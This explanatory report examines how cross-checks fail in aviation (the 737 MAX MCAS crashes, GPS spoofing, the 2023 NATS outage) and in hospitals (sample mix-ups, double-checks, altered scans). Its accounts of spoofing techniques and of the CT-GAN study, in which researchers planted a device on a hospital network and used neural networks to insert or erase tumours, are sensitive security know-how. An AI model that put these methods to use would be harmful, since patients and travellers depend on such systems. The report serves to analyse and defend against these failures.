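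On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal this, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots stopped it with switches that cut off the stabiliser's motor, and landed in Jakarta. They reported some of the faults but not their use of the switches. They could not report that the two sensors disagreed, because the warning for this worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

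The next morning, the aircraft took off again as flight 610, with 189 people on board. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column started shaking, which normally warns of a stall. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. Later, the markers for "too slow" and "too fast" merged on the captain's display, so no speed appeared safe.

The first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude as a second source. The controller said 900 feet, while the captain's display showed 790 and the first officer's showed 1,040. The controller's answer was probably weak corroboration, because controllers usually receive an aircraft's altitude from its own transponder. According to the FAA, Boeing later revised a checklist to stop crews transmitting wrong altitudes through the transponder.

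MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six and a half minutes. The pilots could interrupt it with a switch that tilted the stabiliser the other way, but MCAS reset when they released the switch and could start again five seconds later. The captain countered it for more than five minutes and then handed control to the first officer, who used the switch more briefly. Within a minute, the aircraft was diving at more than 10,000 feet a minute. It crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board.

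The first officer had focused much of his attention on a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which dealt with another effect of the same bad sensor. KNKT found that neither pilot had identified the uncommanded stabiliser movement as the problem they needed to stop. Their flight manual and training had not mentioned MCAS. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but that these pilots took longer.

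After the crash, the FAA concluded from the previous flight that an average crew could identify and correct the fault without being warned about it beforehand. One success was weak evidence for this, since the next crew had failed. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure while Boeing worked on the software.

Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the left control column had also begun to shake and that the aircraft had pitched down four times without a command from the crew. The false reading again made the calculated minimum speed higher than the maximum, FlightGlobal reports.

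American and Ethiopian investigators disagreed about this second accident. The American NTSB found that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and complained that the Ethiopian investigators had left out its evidence. It also blamed the crew's handling and the airline's preparation, while the Ethiopian investigators focused on MCAS, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. Even if the NTSB was right about the crew, handing over to the pilots was a poor default, because the fault produced misleading warnings on their instruments while MCAS kept moving the stabiliser.

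### How the redesign responds to disagreement

The redesigned software compares both sensors once the flaps are up. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS and a related function called Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. A warning light comes on, but the pilots do not have to do anything to stop MCAS. The Lion Air sensor's error was almost four times the 5.5-degree limit.

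Boeing chose a limit of 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow on the two sides of the aircraft. When the readings agree within that limit, the software uses the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and its previous result. For example, if the readings are 4 and 7 degrees and the previous result was 5, the software uses 5. If the second reading then drops from 7 to 2, the middle number is 4, so a 5-degree drop in one reading changes the result by only 1 degree.

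Disabling MCAS is a sensible default when the two sensors disagree, because the software cannot determine which one is wrong and the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Pilots seldom enter the conditions in which MCAS is needed, and the FAA found that the aircraft's basic behaviour in a stall met its rules with or without the system.

The comparison does not protect against every false reading. If the software detects that one sensor has failed electrically, MCAS relies on the other sensor alone. The FAA considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, but that estimate does not cover failures with a common cause.

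Ice could affect both angle-of-attack sensors at once, since they fly through the same air. *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA proposed a safety directive for 737 sensors in August 2026, after investigators traced false stall warnings on another aircraft type, the MD-90, to frozen vanes. If both vanes froze at similar angles, their readings would agree, and comparing them would reveal no fault.

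Boeing therefore also set limits on MCAS that work even if both sensors give false readings. Each time the measured angle rises above the threshold, MCAS can now push the nose down only once, moving the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees. Another limit disables it before repeated activations could leave the pilots unable to hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

### Can a fault or an attacker exploit the stop?

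A fault or an attacker can easily disrupt a system that stops whenever its sources disagree. One false reading from either sensor is enough to stop MCAS.

For ordinary faults, shutting software off when its sensors disagree is usually worth the loss of function. Suppose each of two sensors gives a badly wrong reading on 10 of every 100,000 flights, never on the same flight. Software that uses one sensor acts wrongly on 10 flights, while software that compares both shuts itself off on 20. If a wrongful action does 1,000 units of harm and a needless stop does 100, the totals are 10,000 and 2,000. The comparison is worthwhile as long as a needless stop does less than half as much harm as a wrongful action. For MCAS, the difference is far larger, because a needless stop removes a function that pilots rarely need, while a wrongful action can cause a crash.

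An attacker can cause needless stops much more often than ordinary faults do. At the chemical plant, 11 needless shutdowns cost more than one ignored leak. If an attacker sets off both detectors so often that fewer than 9 per cent of double alarms are real, the operator should no longer shut down on a double alarm alone, which makes her more likely to ignore a real leak. The attacker gains whether the operator keeps shutting down or ignores the alarms, so the operator needs better evidence or a cheaper way to stop.

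A stop does less harm if it affects less of the system. Boeing's software disables two functions and leaves the pilots flying, and a trading halt can suspend one share while the rest of the market stays open. By contrast, a single flight plan shut down automatic processing for all of Britain in 2023. How long a stop lasts also matters. Disabling MCAS for the rest of the flight prevents it from switching on and off repeatedly, but it means a temporary fault can remove the function for hours.

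Designers can also reduce needless stops. The 5.5-degree tolerance and the required duration prevent small or brief differences from disabling MCAS, but they let small errors through and delay the response to large ones.

Another of Boeing's measures shows that reducing needless stops can make checks less independent. The redesigned aircraft has two flight computers that check each other's stabiliser commands. In test flights, a warning light came on because the computers had received slightly different input data. Boeing revised the software to prevent this. To reduce needless warnings, it also made the standby computer use some of the active computer's commands directly. When checking stabiliser commands, the standby computer switches to the same data as the active one. The check can therefore expose a faulty computer, but both computers can make the same wrong calculation from a false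 input, which only the separate comparison of the two sensors can catch.

A third source can sometimes settle the disagreement without anyone having to stop. American law now requires a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" or an equivalent on every 737 MAX, according to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). A computer estimates the synthetic value from other measurements, so ice on the angle-of-attack vanes need not affect it. The law also requires a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, which would have removed one of the Lion Air crew's distractions.

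The 737 MAX 10, the first model with the new system, received its certificate on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that newly certificated aircraft of the other MAX models must have the system from October 2027, and existing ones by October 2029.

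## Air traffic control: false positions and misread flight plans

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart without seeing most of them. They rely on a screen that combines position data from several sources, and on flight plans that show where each aircraft is due to go. Both kinds of information can be in the correct format and still be wrong. False satellite signals have corrupted the position data of thousands of flights since 2023, and in August of that year software misread one valid flight plan, which disrupted air travel across Britain.

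### How a controller knows where an aircraft is

Primary radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so an echo that returns after 1,000 microseconds has made a 300-kilometre round trip to an object 150 kilometres away. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing. Primary radar works even if the aircraft's electronics are off, but an echo does not identify the aircraft, and most primary radars do not measure altitude.

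Secondary radar signals an aircraft's transponder, which replies with an identity code and an altitude. The ground station works out the aircraft's position itself from the timing and direction of the reply. But the altitude comes from the aircraft's own air-pressure instruments, so a controller could offer the Lion Air 737 MAX crew only weak corroboration of their altitude.

An aircraft using Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) calculates its position from satellite signals and broadcasts it about twice a second. Receivers are cheap and can cover places without radar. But the broadcasts have no digital signature, and the ground station receives only the position the aircraft reports.

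Multilateration uses several ground stations that record when the same transmission arrives. If it reaches station A 100 microseconds before station B, the aircraft is 30 kilometres closer to A. Many positions fit that difference, and readings from more stations narrow them down to one. The calculation doesn't use the position the aircraft reports, so it can expose a false one. But the stations' clocks must be synchronized, because an error of one microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by 300 metres.

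### From a false satellite signal to the screen

Jamming drowns satellite signals in noise, and the receiver usually reports that it has lost them. Spoofing replaces the real signals with counterfeit ones, and the receiver calculates a false position, altitude and time from them. Most spoofers are military units trying to divert drones and missiles, and passing airliners pick up the same signals. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), to which 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials contributed, found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civilian aircraft.

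Spoofers often jam the real signals first, so that the receiver can find only the counterfeit ones. Receivers check signals for consistency by recalculating the position with each satellite left out in turn. If the signals fit together much better without one satellite, the receiver ignores that satellite. This test works well against a single faulty satellite, but it detects no error when all the signals are counterfeit and agree with each other.

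The receiver passes the false position to the flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along its route. This computer can also use radio beacons on the ground and an inertial system, which estimates movement from the aircraft's acceleration and rotation. Newer computers choose the source with the highest reported accuracy, and a spoofed receiver can report very high accuracy. According to OPSGROUP, the computer may then reject genuine beacons because their known locations are too far from the false position. Many inertial systems built since about 2010 also use satellite data to correct themselves, although they keep a separate estimate without it.

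The pilots may see their aircraft jump across the map, or they may notice nothing while it drifts off its route. The ADS-B equipment broadcasts the false position because it does not accept positions from other navigation systems. For most of the summer of 2024, aircraft around Cyprus usually received a false position at Beirut airport. A controller in the area with working radar could see that the broadcast was wrong, but one with only ADS-B would have had nothing to compare it with.

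A sudden jump to an airport is easy to notice, and so is a ground speed of zero, which the satellite data showed for an Airbus cruising in the Baghdad control region. But some spoofers broadcast positions that follow realistic paths, which a plausibility check is much less likely to catch.

The receiver may go wrong again hours after the aircraft leaves the spoofed area. It stores each satellite's orbit with an expiry time, and a spoofer can give it false orbits that expire far in the future. Once the aircraft has left, the receiver picks up real signals from other satellites and seems to have recovered. When the satellites with false stored orbits later rise above the horizon, the receiver combines their real signals with the wrong orbits. OPSGROUP suggests that this happened on a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark in August 2024, which was spoofed early on and had an erratic reported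 track for the rest of the journey.

### Which sources share satellite timing

In *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, advises its members to use radar, multilateration or spoken position reports when ADS-B fails. Some of these fallbacks also depend on satellites.

| Source | Uses satellites for position? | Uses satellites for time? |
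|---|---|---|
| Primary radar | No | Some radars do |
| Secondary radar | No | Some radars do |
| ADS-B | Yes | Yes |
| Multilateration | No | Most systems do |
| Pilot's spoken report | If the pilot reads it from satellite navigation | No |

Multilateration is a good check on an aircraft's position when the aircraft picks up false signals far from the ground stations, but a poor one if the same signals reach the stations' clocks. A spoken report can be worse, because a pilot who reads out the position on a spoofed display will confirm the false ADS-B position exactly. A controller's request for the distance from a ground beacon would be more useful.

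Satellite interference can disrupt radar data too, so CANSO goes too far when it writes that a provider whose data comes entirely from primary radar faces no risk from it. In one of CANSO's own cases, from August 2024, every aircraft on one sector's screens jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two disappeared at the edge of the region. Spoofing had affected the satellite clocks of three of the centre's five radars. The antennas still measured distance and direction correctly, but the control centre's software also needs the time of each measurement. For an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, a ten-second timing error shifts the displayed position by 2.5 kilometres.

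The satellite clocks were a common cause of the errors, but the table of radars in an equipment room would not show this. A majority vote among the radars could have made matters worse, because three of the five were wrong. Engineers disconnected the radars from their satellite antennas and synchronised their internal clocks with a time source on the ground, which has worked so far.

ADS-B messages include an estimate of their own accuracy, which CANSO converts to a scale from 0 to 14. Values below 7 count as an incident. This is a reasonable way to detect jamming, but a spoofed receiver may still report high accuracy. Aireon, which collects ADS-B messages by satellite and contributed to CANSO's guidance, also compares the times at which several of its satellites receive the same message. This method, called multilateration, tests the reported position without relying on it.

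### A year in one control region

CANSO also published figures for 2024 from an unnamed control region next to a conflict zone. Controllers there filed 2,653 reports of satellite interference, based on what crews told them, and classified 799 as spoofing. In 513 cases, or about one in five, the crew could not navigate alone and a controller guided them by radar. In 50 cases, aircraft left the route or altitude a controller had approved, 41 by straying to the side and nine by climbing.

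One aircraft turned right after take-off instead of left, towards high ground and arriving traffic. A controller noticed and directed it away. Another aircraft was approaching to land in clear weather when a false terrain warning sounded. Although the published procedure for an abandoned landing stopped at 2,000 feet, the crew climbed to 6,500, and no other aircraft happened to be above them.

The year's only loss of separation happened in June. An aircraft at 37,000 feet received a terrain warning and climbed 400 feet towards another coming the opposite way at 38,000 feet. The two should have stayed at least 1,000 feet apart. Controllers saw the climb in the transponder's altitude, which does not depend on satellites, and warned the crew about the other aircraft. No mountain on Earth reaches 30,000 feet, so the terrain warning had to be false. The crew probably followed their training before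 thinking about it.

The real totals are probably higher, because crews do not report every case and have no clear procedure for doing so. They also cannot report a false position they never noticed.

### How many flights are affected

Worldwide figures are less certain. OPSGROUP estimated that about 300 flights a day encountered spoofing in January 2024 and about 1,500 in August. CANSO, citing the same report, gives a rise from 300 to more than 3,000 incidents a day, including jamming. Adding jamming could explain the higher August figure, but it should have raised the January figure too. In CANSO's region, jamming reports outnumbered spoofing reports by more than two to one.

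OPSGROUP's lower figure fits better with its total of 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August, or about 1,300 a day. But its starting point is also unclear, because the final report gives an average of 300 a day for the first half of 2024, while OPSGROUP's *400% increase in GPS Spoofing; Workgroup established* (2024), published that July, gave 200 for the first quarter and 900 for the second. The final estimates come from algorithms that search ADS-B data for signs of spoofing and miss some cases.

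By late 2024, detections had fallen to about 500 flights a day. The number can change quickly with the fighting. In August 2024, for example, Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig that Russian forces had used for spoofing, and spoofing around the Black Sea dropped significantly. For 2026, CANSO says only that thousands of interference events occur every day, again counting jamming and spoofing together.

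### When most warnings are false

OPSGROUP's greatest safety concern is the terrain warning system. The basic version measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter, so satellite spoofing does not affect it. The enhanced version detects terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's position and altitude with a map of the terrain. False satellite data can trigger false alarms over flat ground or open sea, sometimes long after the aircraft has left the spoofing area.

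Suppose a crew used to get one false terrain warning for every true one, and spoofing adds another 98 false ones. The chance that a given warning is true falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Pilots are then right to trust the warnings less, but if flying into a mountain is 10,000 times as bad as a needless climb, they should still climb whenever the chance that a warning is true exceeds about 0.01 per cent. Even if the risk of meeting other aircraft made a needless climb 50 times as bad, that threshold would rise only to about 0.5 per cent, which is still below 1 per cent.

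Pilots who have other evidence can do better than always obeying or always ignoring the warning. On a clear day they can look out of the window, and at 37,000 feet they can rule out terrain. In cloud near mountains, they should climb. But they have only seconds to decide, and repeated false alarms may lead them to hesitate in that case.

A false terrain warning can also suppress a true warning about another aircraft, because the terrain system takes priority. In the June incident, this could have removed the last automatic protection just as the crew climbed towards oncoming traffic.

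### Experiments with pilots and controllers

In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues measured how pilots respond to repeated false alarms. They had 30 airline pilots fly a simulator while a collision-avoidance system reacted to aircraft that did not exist. Such a system warns of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, instructs the crew to climb or descend. Some pilots said they normally got at most one such instruction a year. In the experiment, up to ten false aircraft approached during a flight of about half an hour.

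All but one of the pilots followed the instructions while the system was fully on. Most lowered its alert setting after an average of four or five instructions. By the end, 15 had set it to give warnings without instructions, 11 had switched it off, and four had left it fully on. One pilot compared the effect to "crying wolf". Most had correctly worked out that the aircraft were false, but those who switched the system off also lost its protection against real ones.

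In another test, Smith and colleagues shifted the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway by about two kilometres, so pilots who followed it would land too far along. No alarm sounded, but 26 of the 30 pilots abandoned their first approach, on average with little more than a minute to go, and the other four saw the problem and landed by eye. Many recognised the error once they could see the lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too high. The lights were a second source that did not depend on the beam, but in thick fog the pilots would have seen them much later.

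The pilots knew that the study was about cyber attacks, which probably made them more suspicious than usual. They also flew alone, on gaming computers with controls unlike an Airbus's, and 26 of them said the set-up limited them at least somewhat. A second pilot could have helped diagnose the faults, and a real controller could have checked the false traffic against radar.

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested how thirty student pilots responded to false navigation data that set off no alarm. The students flew a simulated light aircraft in three scenarios. In one, false distances and headings led them towards the wrong airport. In another, false data led them to the wrong one of two parallel runways in poor weather. In the third, the displayed speed dropped to zero after take-off. Beginners took 52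 seconds on average to respond, students with a private licence took 47 and the most experienced group took 42.

All the students at first suspected a failed instrument. This was a sensible guess that can lead to the right action if the pilot then turns to other instruments. But some students followed the false data or began the wrong emergency procedure, and others let the aircraft get dangerously low or slow. The more experienced students handled the scenarios better and were more likely to radio for help.

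The experiment was harder than reality in that participants had no controller or warning system. It was easier in that the simulator could not falsify the moving map, so anyone who looked at it in the first scenario could see the true route. Two scenarios also falsified the airspeed, which satellite spoofing would not change because aircraft normally measure it from air pressure. The gap in response times is only suggestive, because the statistical threshold Durieux and colleagues give for it does not fit a comparison of 30 people in three groups.

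Researchers have studied controllers less. In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced Swedish controllers to identify six kinds of attack on ADS-B, including cloned aircraft, false altitudes and aircraft that appeared to stand still in the air. After a practice run, each controller did one measured run with a short briefing and another after watching a training video. Controllers earned 100 points for a correct identification within a minute and fewer for a slower one, and lost 100 for a wrong or missing one. The researchers then weighted the points by difficulty and divided the total by the number of attacks.

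The average score was −391 before the video and −199 after it. Seven of the eight controllers improved, but none reached zero in either run. Controllers could lose at most 100 points for missing an attack, so an average of −391 implies roughly three or more wrong reports for every attack. Some of these reports may have named the wrong kind of attack, while others may have flagged a genuine aircraft as false. Dismissing a genuine aircraft could be more dangerous than believing in a false one, because a controller might direct other traffic through the airspace it occupies.

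The study had no control group, so the improvement may have come from practice rather than the video. Because the attacks were random, some runs could have been harder than others. The controllers were also using an unfamiliar program set at Venice airport and had to type their instructions. One said the equipment at work would have helped to distinguish a pilot's error from an attack. The low scores are evidence that people find it hard to spot false aircraft on a screen alone, but weaker evidence that Swedish controllers would miss them at work.

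### What reading back an instruction can catch

In Hagl and colleagues' simulator, the controllers could not speak to the pilots. At work, the radio gives controllers another way to catch errors. A pilot has to repeat important instructions, such as a new altitude, and the controller checks this readback for mistakes.

A readback fails as a check if the controller does not notice that it differs from the clearance. In February 1989, a controller at Kuala Lumpur cleared a Flying Tiger cargo aircraft to descend to 2,400 feet with the words "two four zero zero". The captain apparently heard the "two" as "to" and read back "four zero zero". The controller did not correct him, and the aircraft hit a hill, killing all four people on board. A listener who expects the right number can easily hear it even when the readback is wrong.

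Controllers can hold to an expectation even after a pilot directly corrects it. On 25 December 2024, the pilot of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight to Grozny in Russia reported that he had lost both satellite receivers and asked for an approach using a radio beacon. According to CANSO, the controller later asked him to confirm that he wanted a satellite-based approach. The pilot said that he did not and repeated that both receivers had failed, but the controller told him to expect one. A missile later struck the aircraft, which crashed at Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. The confusion over the approach did not cause the crash.

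Satellite interference can make such misunderstandings more likely. Controllers and crews often exchange text messages by data link, which reduces mishearing, but the messages carry the time from the aircraft's clock. If spoofing changes the clock, the ground system may break the connection, and the crew and controllers have to use the radio when controllers are already busy guiding lost aircraft. CANSO also notes that no standard phrases exist for reporting interference or an emergency climb.

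Even a perfect readback does not show that the instruction was right. If a controller turns an aircraft because the screen shows it in the wrong place, the pilot can still repeat the turn word for word. To catch that error, the pilot would have to report something the controller does not know, such as a mountain ahead.

### The British flight-plan failure of 2023

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris reached NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over Britain. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, explains how the company's software misread the plan.

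A flight plan lists the points along a route by short codes. The European system that distributes these plans had added more points, as it normally does. The British software then had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave British airspace. It found the entry point, but when it looked for an exit, it accepted only points that were also in the airline's original plan. This ruled out the two nearest candidates, which the European system had added. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France, but the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

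The software had matched a correct code to the wrong place, so the flight appeared to leave Britain long before it arrived. A plausibility check flagged this as impossible. The software then shut itself down, rather than setting the plan aside, to avoid sending wrong data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, which would have protected it against a fire or a broken cable. But it ran the same program, so it failed too. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800.

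| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops |
| 11:00 | Flights limited to 360 an hour |
| 12:30 | Limit cut to 60 an hour |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the software's manufacturer |
| 13:00 | Limit cut to 30 an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | Last limits end |

Engineers restarted the software several times without success. The system that delivered the plans removed each one from its queue only after the software had processed it, so every new connection brought the same plan back. The engineers could not tell from the error log which plan had caused the failure. Once the manufacturer joined, it took about 20 minutes to isolate it. Following their procedures, the engineers had gone through three levels of support before they called the people who understood how the two systems worked together.

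According to NATS, the failure caused no safety incidents. The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and its review panel put the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million.

NATS defends the shutdown by arguing that the software could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many, and that deleting a plan could leave a controller without information about a real aircraft. These are good reasons not to discard plans silently, but they do not require a full shutdown. Staff at seven terminals could together enter about 60 plans an hour, so one person would have needed roughly seven minutes to enter the faulty plan by hand. The software could have set that plan aside, raised an alarm, and shut down only if several more plans failed. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should not have let a plan that had stopped the main system reach the backup.

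A backup with different software might have kept working. More than 3,000 points around the world share their codes with others, and NATS had required the program to handle this, but the manufacturer left out the necessary logic. Another team might have included it, but the manufacturer said this part was harder to program than expected, and separate teams tend to make the same mistakes on hard parts. NATS uses diverse software for radio and radar, but considers it expensive to develop and test.

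The software had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018, and this combination had never occurred. With no failures in 15 million independent trials, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one in five million, which would mean a shutdown every 20 months at about three million plans a year.

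## Healthcare: wrong patients, altered images and false records

A nurse takes blood from the woman in bed 6 but labels the tube with the name of the woman in bed 7. The laboratory measures the haemoglobin correctly and files the result under the name on the tube, so the doctor treating the woman in bed 7 acts on another patient's result. Testing the same tube again would not reveal the error, because the result would be the same.

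Laboratories reject tubes with missing or contradictory details. *Audit of Group and Save Sample Rejection* (2026), a study of hip-fracture patients at a British hospital, notes that staff then have to take blood again and surgery may start late. This check would not catch a tube that holds one patient's blood but is labelled with another patient's complete details.

### Comparing a result with the patient's earlier ones

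A delta check flags a result that differs too much from the same patient's previous one. Two researchers proposed it in 1974 specifically to find misidentified samples, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*.

The check works best on quantities that differ between people but hardly change within one person. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, gives the average volume of a red blood cell as an example. Suppose people's averages vary around 90 femtolitres with a standard deviation of 4.5, while repeated readings from one person have a standard deviation of only 1. A laboratory that flags any change of more than 4.2 femtolitres will flag about 0.3 per cent of correctly labelled samples and 52 per cent of mix-ups. For a quantity that varies as much within a person as between people, limits with the same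 false-alarm rate would catch only about 3 per cent of mix-ups.

Even the better test produces mostly false alarms. In 2003, an international survey by Walter Dzik and colleagues found that about 1 tube in 2,000 contained another person's blood. At that rate, 100,000 samples would include 50 mix-ups. The test would flag 26 of them, along with about 270 correctly labelled samples.

Applying delta checks to more tests catches more mix-ups but soon overwhelms staff with flags. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* (Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, 2021) set limits for 19 quantities so that 10 per cent of changes between patients' consecutive results fell outside them. If a laboratory applied such limits to ten unrelated quantities, about 65 per cent of patients with correctly labelled samples would get at least one flag. *National recommendations of the Working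 Group for Post-analytics* (2025) therefore advises laboratories to use delta checks only for frequently ordered tests with little variation within a person. It adds that the most common collection and handling errors revealed by delta checks are still misidentified samples and samples diluted by a drip.

A flag may also mean that the patient has become seriously ill, and a patient with no earlier results gets no protection at all.

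### A second sample before a transfusion

Mislabelled tubes are especially dangerous when the laboratory uses them to find a patient's blood group, because red cells of the wrong group can kill. In 1996, British patients had an estimated 1 in 30,000 risk of receiving the wrong blood and a 1 in 500,000 risk of catching HIV from a transfusion, according to *Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT) haemovigilance and progress is improving transfusion safety*.

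Many hospitals therefore want two separately drawn samples before they give blood to a new patient. Suppose that 48 per cent of patients have group O, 38 per cent A, 10 per cent B and 4 per cent AB, roughly as in Britain. Two random patients then have the same group 39 per cent of the time, so a correct second sample exposes 61 per cent of mix-ups. In the other 39 per cent, the patient would still get blood of the right group. If the laboratory always supplied exactly the group it had found, about 34 per cent of mix-ups would lead to an incompatible transfusion, and a correct second sample would expose all of these.

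The rule fails if a nurse fills both tubes at once. If she is at the wrong bed, or puts the wrong name on both tubes, the laboratory receives two matching samples. She may even send one tube an hour later with a later time on the label, which makes the samples look as if they were taken separately.

If 1 tube in 2,000 contains the wrong blood and the errors are independent, both tubes are wrong for 1 new patient in 4 million. If staff fill the two tubes together for 1 patient in 10, both contain the same wrong blood for 1 patient in 20,000, which is 200 times as often. The second sample would be safer if a different person took it after asking the patient's name and reading the wristband again.

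*Association of Anaesthetists guidelines* (2025) requires staff to label samples at the patient's side, but does not always require two new samples if a suitable older one is on file. An older sample may be the better check because it comes from a separate visit to the bedside. But it would mislead the laboratory if the earlier patient had used someone else's identity.

A mistaken transfusion can also distort the test that would reveal it. *Mismatched transfusion of 8 AB0-incompatible units of packed red blood cells* describes a patient with group O who received eight incompatible units. A bedside test then gave the wrong blood group, probably because the sample contained both the patient's cells and the donors'.

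### Orders placed for the wrong patient

A doctor with several patients' records open can enter a prescription in the wrong one. More than 99.9 per cent of orders in American hospitals are for the correct patient, but about 600,000 a year are for the wrong one, according to *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*.

Researchers find wrong-patient orders by searching for orders that a clinician cancels within minutes and then places for someone else. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (2026) counted 11,537 such events among 21.4 million orders placed in 2018, or about 1 in 1,850. The method misses errors that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to reach a patient. It also counts some deliberate changes of plan. When Jason Adelman and his colleagues telephoned clinicians soon after such events,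 about three-quarters confirmed they had chosen the wrong patient.

In a trial published in 2013, Adelman's group randomly assigned more than 4,000 clinicians to the usual ordering system or one of two prompts. A prompt that displayed the patient's identity and asked for a click reduced the odds of a cancelled and re-entered order by 16 per cent, while one that made clinicians type the patient's initials, sex and age reduced them by 40 per cent. Clinicians can click without reading, but they have to look at the record to type the details. In a later trial, the group found no significant benefit from limiting clinicians to one open record at a time.

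Photographs take less effort. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) reports 40 per cent lower odds of such an event in a paediatric hospital system when the record showed the patient's picture. The study was not a randomised trial, so children with photographs on file may differ from the others in ways the adjustments missed. But the effect makes sense, because a doctor who has just seen the child can compare the picture with her own memory, which does not depend on the record.

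### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before giving it. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose alone. In a "primed" check, the first nurse might say "This is 5 milligrams for Sam, all right?" and the second agrees. Hospital records may show the same two signatures either way, and *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) warns that a documented check is not necessarily an independent one.

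Johanna Westbrook and her colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital and compared what they saw with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of these (1 per cent) independently and 3,296 (92.5 per cent) after priming, meaning the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second. The remaining 231 received an incomplete check or none. Among the doses that required a double-check, those that got one did not have significantly fewer errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, so checking 1,000 doses would take about 107 hours.

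These results, published in 2021, are evidence against primed checks, but they include only 36 independent checks, too few to tell us much about that method. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a dose voluntarily. Choosing to check may have made them more attentive, or they may have been more careful nurses to begin with.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking is better than single-checking, partly because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent.

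Staff may skip much of a double-check even in an exercise about drug safety. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Only 60 per cent noticed that the name on the wristband differed from the name in the electronic record.

### Tumours added to scans and removed from them

Radiologists normally assume that the scans they read have not been altered. Mirsky and colleagues (*CT-GAN*, 2019) tested what happens if malware changes a scan before a radiologist sees it. They trained one neural network to add lung tumours to three-dimensional CT scans and another to remove them. Each network redrew a small cube of the scan to fit the surrounding tissue.

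With a hospital's permission, researchers tried to intercept its scans. They waited for cleaners to open the doors at night, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the scanner and the network. They could then control the computer from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. The hospital's network sent the scans without effective encryption, so the computer could read and alter them.

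Three radiologists who did not know the experiment's purpose then examined 80 scans. On average, the attack fooled them on 99.2 per cent of added tumours and 95.8 per cent of removed ones. An AI program that had won a lung-cancer screening competition diagnosed cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours, so it would have confirmed the radiologists' mistake.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70 per cent for added tumours but only to 90 per cent for removed ones. A radiologist who has been warned can examine a suspicious tumour closely, but a removed tumour leaves nothing to examine. Later tests are also more likely to expose an added tumour, because a doctor who sees one will probably order a biopsy, which could show that it isn't there, but may order no further tests after a clear scan.

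Mirsky and colleagues recommended that scanners digitally sign each scan. The standard file format already allowed this, but they had not seen any hospital use such signatures. But a signature would not reveal that a technician had scanned one patient under another's name.

### Wholly synthetic X-rays

Forgers no longer need to train a neural network to make fake medical images. In 2025, Mickael Tordjman and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make X-rays and mixed 77 of them with 77 real ones. Seventeen radiologists from six countries diagnosed the images without knowing the study's purpose. Their diagnoses were correct about 92 per cent of the time on both real and fake images, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*.

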